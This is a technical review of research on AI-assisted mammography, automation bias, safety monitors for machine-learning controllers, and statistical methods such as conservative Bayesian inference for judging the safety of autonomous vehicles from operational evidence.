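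In a British trial, fifty readers had looked at 180 cases with and without R2 ImageChecker, a commercial tool. On average, the tool's prompts had no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy patients they recalled. But the tool had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how its mistakes affect readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore ran an experiment with many more of these misses. They describe it in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, the paper that later won the Stauffer Award.

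They gave 20 readers from the trial a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The tool had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put its prompts in the wrong place on 11, and left nine with no prompts. Nobody told the readers that the tool would do so much worse than before. The readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% with prompts in the earlier trial.

The new cancers might simply have been harder, so the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without prompts. These readers recalled 68%. The gap was largest where the tool had marked nothing:

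| What the tool did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with prompts | Recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Put prompts only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

The right-hand column shows that the cancers the tool left unmarked were also harder for people to find. Readers who never saw the tool's output missed more than half of them, but only a tenth of those it had marked correctly. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, according to six experienced readers. Excluding those cancers, readers with prompts recalled 61% and those without recalled 73%, still a statistically significant difference.

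Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the rest of the gap may be automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, or the lack of it. The tool put about two prompts on an average case, most of them false alarms, so a film with none could seem reassuring. A reader might then search it less carefully. Or she might decide that something ambiguous was harmless because the tool had not marked it, although its makers had designed it to help find abnormalities, not to judge them. The authors add that relying on a missing prompt can be a reasonable policy, even if it sometimes leads to a wrong decision.

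The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with prompts also recalled fewer patients in every category, including healthy ones, so they may just have been less inclined to recall anyone. Lack of qualifications is an unlikely explanation, since 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. Also, half of the cases were cancers, far more than in real screening. The results are good evidence that wrong prompts can mislead experts, but they don't show how often this happens in a clinic.

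The group also went back to the original trial, which had found no effect on average, to see whether prompts affected some decisions differently from others. Their regression analysis found that prompts had both good and bad effects, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the case's difficulty, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues published a full reanalysis in 2013 as *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. One option in such cases is to adjust the tool to the person using it. Strigini, Gadala and Ayton wrote a report in 2021 on setting the threshold for computer alerts according to the user and the task.

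The older tools in these studies had other problems as well. Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined more than 429,000 mammogram results and found more false alarms and 20% more biopsies after clinics introduced CAD, according to Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*. CAD's use in screening still rose from 39% to 74% between 2004 and 2008, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CAD has little effect on radiologists' diagnoses*.

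Newer tools do much better. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*, reported on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI, and did so without raising more false alarms. Two radiologists are also a diverse pair, so the trial compared one kind of backup with another. The result is compatible with some automation bias, because AI can help radiologists find many cancers and still mislead them about a few that it misses.

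Warning people that AI can make mistakes may reduce the bias. Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in a medical setting and concluded, as their title puts it, that *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Strigini returned to the subject the same year in a workshop paper, "Not only overreliance: a broader view of AI-congruent human error".

### Safety monitors for machine learning

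Some systems have a safety monitor, a separate component that watches the main controller and intervenes when the controller is about to do something dangerous. The monitor need not be able to do the controller's job, but its value depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the controller. Littlewood and colleagues made this point about defensive software in general in 2001. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli examined controllers that use machine learning in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, which City Research Online lists among the papers at SAFECOMP 2022, a computer safety conference.

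Machine learning complicates matters because further training changes which mistakes the controller makes. Suppose a car's controller makes 100 dangerous errors in a million miles and the monitor catches 90 of them. More training removes 70 of the errors that the monitor would have caught, but introduces 10 new ones that it cannot catch. The controller now makes only 40 dangerous errors, but the monitor catches just 20 of them. The other 20 get through, up from 10 before, so the car is less safe. The monitor's 90% success rate was measured with the old controller and would have to be measured again with the new one.

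## Assessing autonomous vehicles and machine learning from operation

Controllers that use machine learning change with every round of training and are hard to check by inspection. Engineers normally derive a program from its requirements and can verify the steps in between, but a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, without such steps. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which Strigini co-wrote with Zhao, Salako and others, concludes that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, making evidence from operation more important.

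Strigini has argued since 1993 that operating a system before it enters service cannot, on its own, show that its failure rate is very low. Since 2019 he and his colleagues have tried to conclude as much as they safely can from driving records, mainly by combining them with other evidence.

### How many miles are enough

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013 (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile). In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used classical statistics to calculate how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe. If the cars' true rate were exactly the human one, their chance of driving n miles without a fatal accident would be about e^(−n × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸), which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and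 a half years to drive that far.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) states that ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of automated driving functions, uses the same formula to set the distance for test drives. The formula applies only if the test routes cover the relevant hazards well enough.

In December 2025, Derek Jones complained on a system safety mailing list that the RAND study put simplistic assumptions into a basic formula. Strigini (2025) defended the study in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He wrote that its argument assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, but that its conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

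The required distance is becoming achievable. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven about 20 million autonomous miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. By September 2025, by its own count, it had driven about 127 million miles without a driver. Waymo has reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Because injury crashes are far more common than deaths, this mileage provides much stronger evidence about injury crashes than about deaths.

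Waymo drove most of these miles after it had permission to carry passengers, so they do not refute RAND's argument. RAND asked how anyone could justify allowing mass operation. In the same discussion, Strigini distinguished this problem from judging a fleet that has already been operating for some time.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's 95% means that cars worse than the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the cars are safe enough. A Bayesian calculation gives that probability, but it requires a prior, and with no fatalities in the data the result depends heavily on which prior is used. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, the required mileage matches RAND's figure to within a mile. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, which gives more weight to very low rates, it is only about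 176 million miles. Neither prior represents what anyone knows about a particular car.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior. She chooses an engineering goal ε, a failure rate well below the required bound p, and states her confidence θ that the car meets it. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and CBI finds the one that gives the least confidence in the bound p after the test.

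With no failures, the worst prior has just two points. It puts all of θ at exactly ε, because that is the highest rate that still meets the goal, and a car with that rate is the least likely of the good ones to pass. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p. A much worse car would probably have a fatality during the test and give itself away, so the hardest case to detect is one that only just misses the bound. No probability goes between ε and p, since cars there would also satisfy the bound. After n miles without a fatality, Bayes' theorem then gives:

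confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set the bound p at the human rate and the goal ε a hundred times lower, at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. If the prior probability θ that the car meets the goal is 0.9, the assessor reaches 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than p after 69 million miles with a clean record. A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of a clean record over that distance, and a car just above the bound has a 47% chance. Weighting these chances by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.893 and 0.047, and the first is 95% of the total.

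The required driving is less than RAND's entirely because of θ, the assessor's prior confidence. She starts 90% confident, so the driving only has to raise her confidence to 95%. If she had started at 95%, she would not have needed any driving.

| Method | Starting belief | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (RAND) | None stated | 275 million |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | All rates equally likely | 275 million |
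| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | Very low rates favoured | 176 million |
| CBI | 90% confident of the goal | 69 million |
| CBI | 50% confident of the goal | 273 million |
| CBI | 10% confident of the goal | 476 million |

The assessor therefore needs grounds for being 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver before it has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a safety monitor that uses no machine learning and has a simple job, such as bringing the car to a stop. Engineers could verify the monitor by conventional methods, and the history of similar systems would show how often such verification had been right. This approach is plausible for a simple monitor, but the monitor also has to detect when the car should stop, and its value changes as the main controller learns. Zhao and colleagues say that finding support for such strong beliefs needs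 more research. The difficulty is much the same as in 1993, though CBI at least makes the assessor state the belief openly.

The method is easier to use when the requirement is modest. For a farm or factory vehicle with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a bound of one in 1,000, an assessor who is 90% sure the vehicle meets the goal needs about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the classical method.

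Under the same assumptions, one fatality raises the CBI requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, whereas the classical requirement rises only from 275 to 435 million. The CBI figure rises more because the worst prior changes once a failure has occurred. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵, since a tyre or engine can always fail. After a fatality, the worst prior puts the good cars at this floor, where a fatality would be almost impossible, so the accident is strong evidence that the car is not one of them. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² cuts the requirement to about 920 million miles, so the result depends heavily on a number that few people could estimate with any confidence.

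The methods still require very different mileages after many fatalities. With 43 fatal accidents, showing a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers requires 6.4 billion miles under a uniform prior and 79 billion under CBI.

### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume that the car doesn't change, but developers keep updating their cars. One response is to extrapolate from past improvement. Companies testing in California have to report disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the car, and these have become rarer. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's reports and found that the models gave useful forecasts of disengagements, especially after correction for their past errors.

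They recommended such forecasts for planning tests, not for judging safety. A nervous driver may take over needlessly, and an inattentive one may miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the car improves, its driver may trust it more and watch it less, so disengagements could fall faster than danger does. A company that wants to report few disengagements has a reason to discourage them. Even with a perfect measure, a long trend of improvement does not guarantee that the latest update was an improvement.

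A better argument is that the new version, or the same car in a new city, is no worse than what came before. Regulators already accept such arguments for medical devices and railways. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) studied them in *On reliability assessment…* for the case where old software is replaced by a version believed to be better. Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to cars the same year, and papers up to 2024 extended it, including to cases where an assessor has some confidence that the software is free of faults.

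The assessor also specifies φ, her confidence that the new failure rate is no higher than the old. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million failure-free miles that justified 95% confidence in its first city. To justify the same confidence in a second city, it needs no more miles if φ is 1, about 19 million more if φ is 0.99, and about 170 million more if φ is 0.8.

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the car needed in the first city, even though it started there with no record, because the assessor was 90% sure that the car met the engineering goal there. For the second city, she has given only her 80% confidence in a comparison, with no direct opinion about the goal. If she has good reasons to expect the car to meet the goal there too, she should include them.

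More driving in the first city reduces the number of miles needed in the second, but only up to a point. Under the worst prior, an extremely long clean record is explained by the first city having been exceptionally safe for the car, while the second is not. The small doubt about the comparison then dominates, and the number of miles needed in the second city rises again.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give a more modest example of what old evidence is worth, using a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They count short traffic situations, called scenarios, instead of miles. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer, and they take this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% confidence in each season that the car fails in at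 most one scenario in 10,000, and ask about a bound of one in 1,000.

On these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, and further winter driving adds little. This equivalence is approximate. With no winter evidence, the ordinary CBI formula gives 0.827 rather than their 0.844, and they leave out the proof of their theorem. Going from 14% and 9% to "90% confident" is also a matter of judgement. Still, it seems right to give old evidence some weight but much less than new evidence, whereas companies and regulators often count it either in full or not at all.

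### Doubt and staged deployment

CBI takes seriously the chance that the assessor's main belief is wrong. In Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, the same reasoning covers every safety claim that a regulator accepts. Careful processes sometimes approve a dangerous system, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. Suppose the claimed chance of an accident is q_L, the assessor has confidence p_L in the claim, and if it is wrong the chance is no worse than q_H. Then:

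chance of an accident on the next demand ≤ p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gave fellow dependability researchers an example about airliners. If 90% of newly certified models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but the other 10% have an accident on one in a hundred, a passenger on an early flight of a new model should assume a risk of about one in a thousand. The figures are only illustrative, but nearly all of that risk comes from the 10%, so proving a figure even lower than one in ten million with the same 90% confidence would hardly reduce it.

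Safe operation then reduces the risk that a careful person should assume, because a very bad system would soon have an accident. The reduction can be slow. Someone who is 80% sure that the chance of an accident per demand is at most 10⁻⁵ needs about 1,000 demands without an accident before she can claim even 10⁻⁴.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, add that a weaker fallback claim can reduce the risk during early operation. In the airliner example, if engineers could be certain that even a model that failed to meet its main claim would have no more than one accident in 10,000 flights, the initial bound would fall from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000. Regulators tend to welcome such extra evidence, and Strigini thinks they are right to, although it would be superfluous if they were sure of the main claim.

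The weak point is the value of p_L. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have turned out wrong, and by how much. Strigini said in 2025 that a report would follow on airworthiness directives, the orders regulators issue to correct unsafe aircraft.

If safety is most uncertain in early operation, it makes sense to start with few vehicles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out this policy for autonomous cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Each stage of deployment limits how much driving people are exposed to, and if it goes well, its record supports a prediction of safety for a larger next stage.

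The formula that Rushby and colleagues applied to new aircraft types, where each period of safe flying supports confidence in the next, shows why this can work. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a car will never have a fatal accident, and knows nothing about its fatal accident rate if that belief is wrong. No real car is perfect, but a sufficiently low fatal accident rate gives almost the same result. However far the fleet has driven without a fatal accident, it has at least about a 97% chance of covering the same distance again without one, and at least about a 93% chance of covering nine times that distance. A developer who doubles the total mileage at each stage therefore never relies on a prediction far beyond the evidence.

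Staged deployment still leaves the first passengers and the people around them at risk. Another RAND report favoured adopting autonomous cars quickly, before anyone could prove them safe enough, to make roads safer sooner. Strigini replied that this raises an ethical question about transferring risk between future and present users.

### Testing by scenario

Most of the industry tests cars on selected dangerous scenarios, often in simulation, rather than driving hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their safety. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, including Strigini and Popov, find in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that this approach does not yet show when to stop testing or how much risk remains. A tester may cover every scenario on a list and still not know how often the car will crash, because coverage does not measure how often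 each scenario occurs on the road.

Scenario testing may not be the best way to find faults. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model that Strigini, Littlewood and others published in 1998. In the adapted model, a car has one fault, which the developers fix as soon as a test reveals it. If the car fails in a fraction q of ordinary driving situations, its expected failure rate after t random tests is q(1 − q)ᵗ. Tests of selected scenarios do better only if they are more likely than random tests to trigger the fault.

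Suppose a tester divides traffic into ten kinds of scenario and tests each one 100 times. If a fault affects only one kind and causes a failure in 1% of those cases, she has a 37% chance of missing it. If that kind makes up only 1% of real driving, 1,000 tests sampled at random from real driving would miss the fault 90% of the time, so testing each kind equally is much better. If it makes up half of real driving, the random tests would miss the fault less than 1% of the time. Random tests also tend to find the faults that matter most, while a search aimed at finding faults may turn up many that would hardly ever cause a failure on the road.

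Simulation adds another source of doubt. In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but they reach only 83%. They run more simulations, then improve the simulator, and finally meet their target. They can now simulate 50,000 scenarios and estimate the near-miss rate very precisely.

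That precision is partly illusory, as Zhao and colleagues recognise, because the simulator has matched only a small road sample, which may itself be unrepresentative. If the measure were deaths instead of near misses, the road sample would probably contain none, and a simulator that produced no deaths would match it perfectly. They argue that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physics and development. Their proposed models are at an early stage, and the paper explains the problem better than it solves it.

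### When conservative methods are too optimistic

CBI gives the most pessimistic answer consistent with the assessor's beliefs, but only for one question and one model of how failures happen. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2020 that different questions have different worst-case priors. An assessor who finds the prior that gives the highest expected failure rate, and then uses it to calculate her confidence in a bound, will be too optimistic.

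The usual model also treats each mile as independent of the last. Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for doubt about this assumption. A long record without failures might then mean that the car is safe, that one easy mile has tended to follow another, or that the testers have been missing failures. As the record grows, confidence in the bound on the failure rate first rises and then falls, because the last two explanations account for an unbroken run better than a small but real failure rate does. A few isolated failures can help, since they show that failures do occur and that the tests can detect them. Nobody expects a car that drives by machine learning to be completely free of faults, but for software that might be, confidence does not fall in this way.

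Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem in the data. They consider a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by intervening when it should not or by missing a real danger. A coarse log records that the monitor failed but not how. When the log contains no failures, the missing detail does not change the number of failure-free decisions an assessor needs.

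After one failure, the level of detail in the log can greatly change how much more evidence an assessor needs. In one example, a monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first mistake. An assessor with the coarse log needs roughly another 10 billion correct decisions to regain her earlier confidence. One who knows the type of mistake, and has evidence for a minimum rate of each type, needs about 10 trillion. Without that evidence, no number is enough. A good monitor might almost never make this particular kind of mistake, so seeing one is a strong sign that the monitor is not good. The assessor with the coarse log misses this sign because she can't tell which kind of mistake occurred.

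The numbers are illustrative and far beyond any real test, but Salako and Muhammad offer a practical remedy. An assessor who does not know which types of failure occurred should repeat the calculation for every possible combination and accept the lowest confidence.
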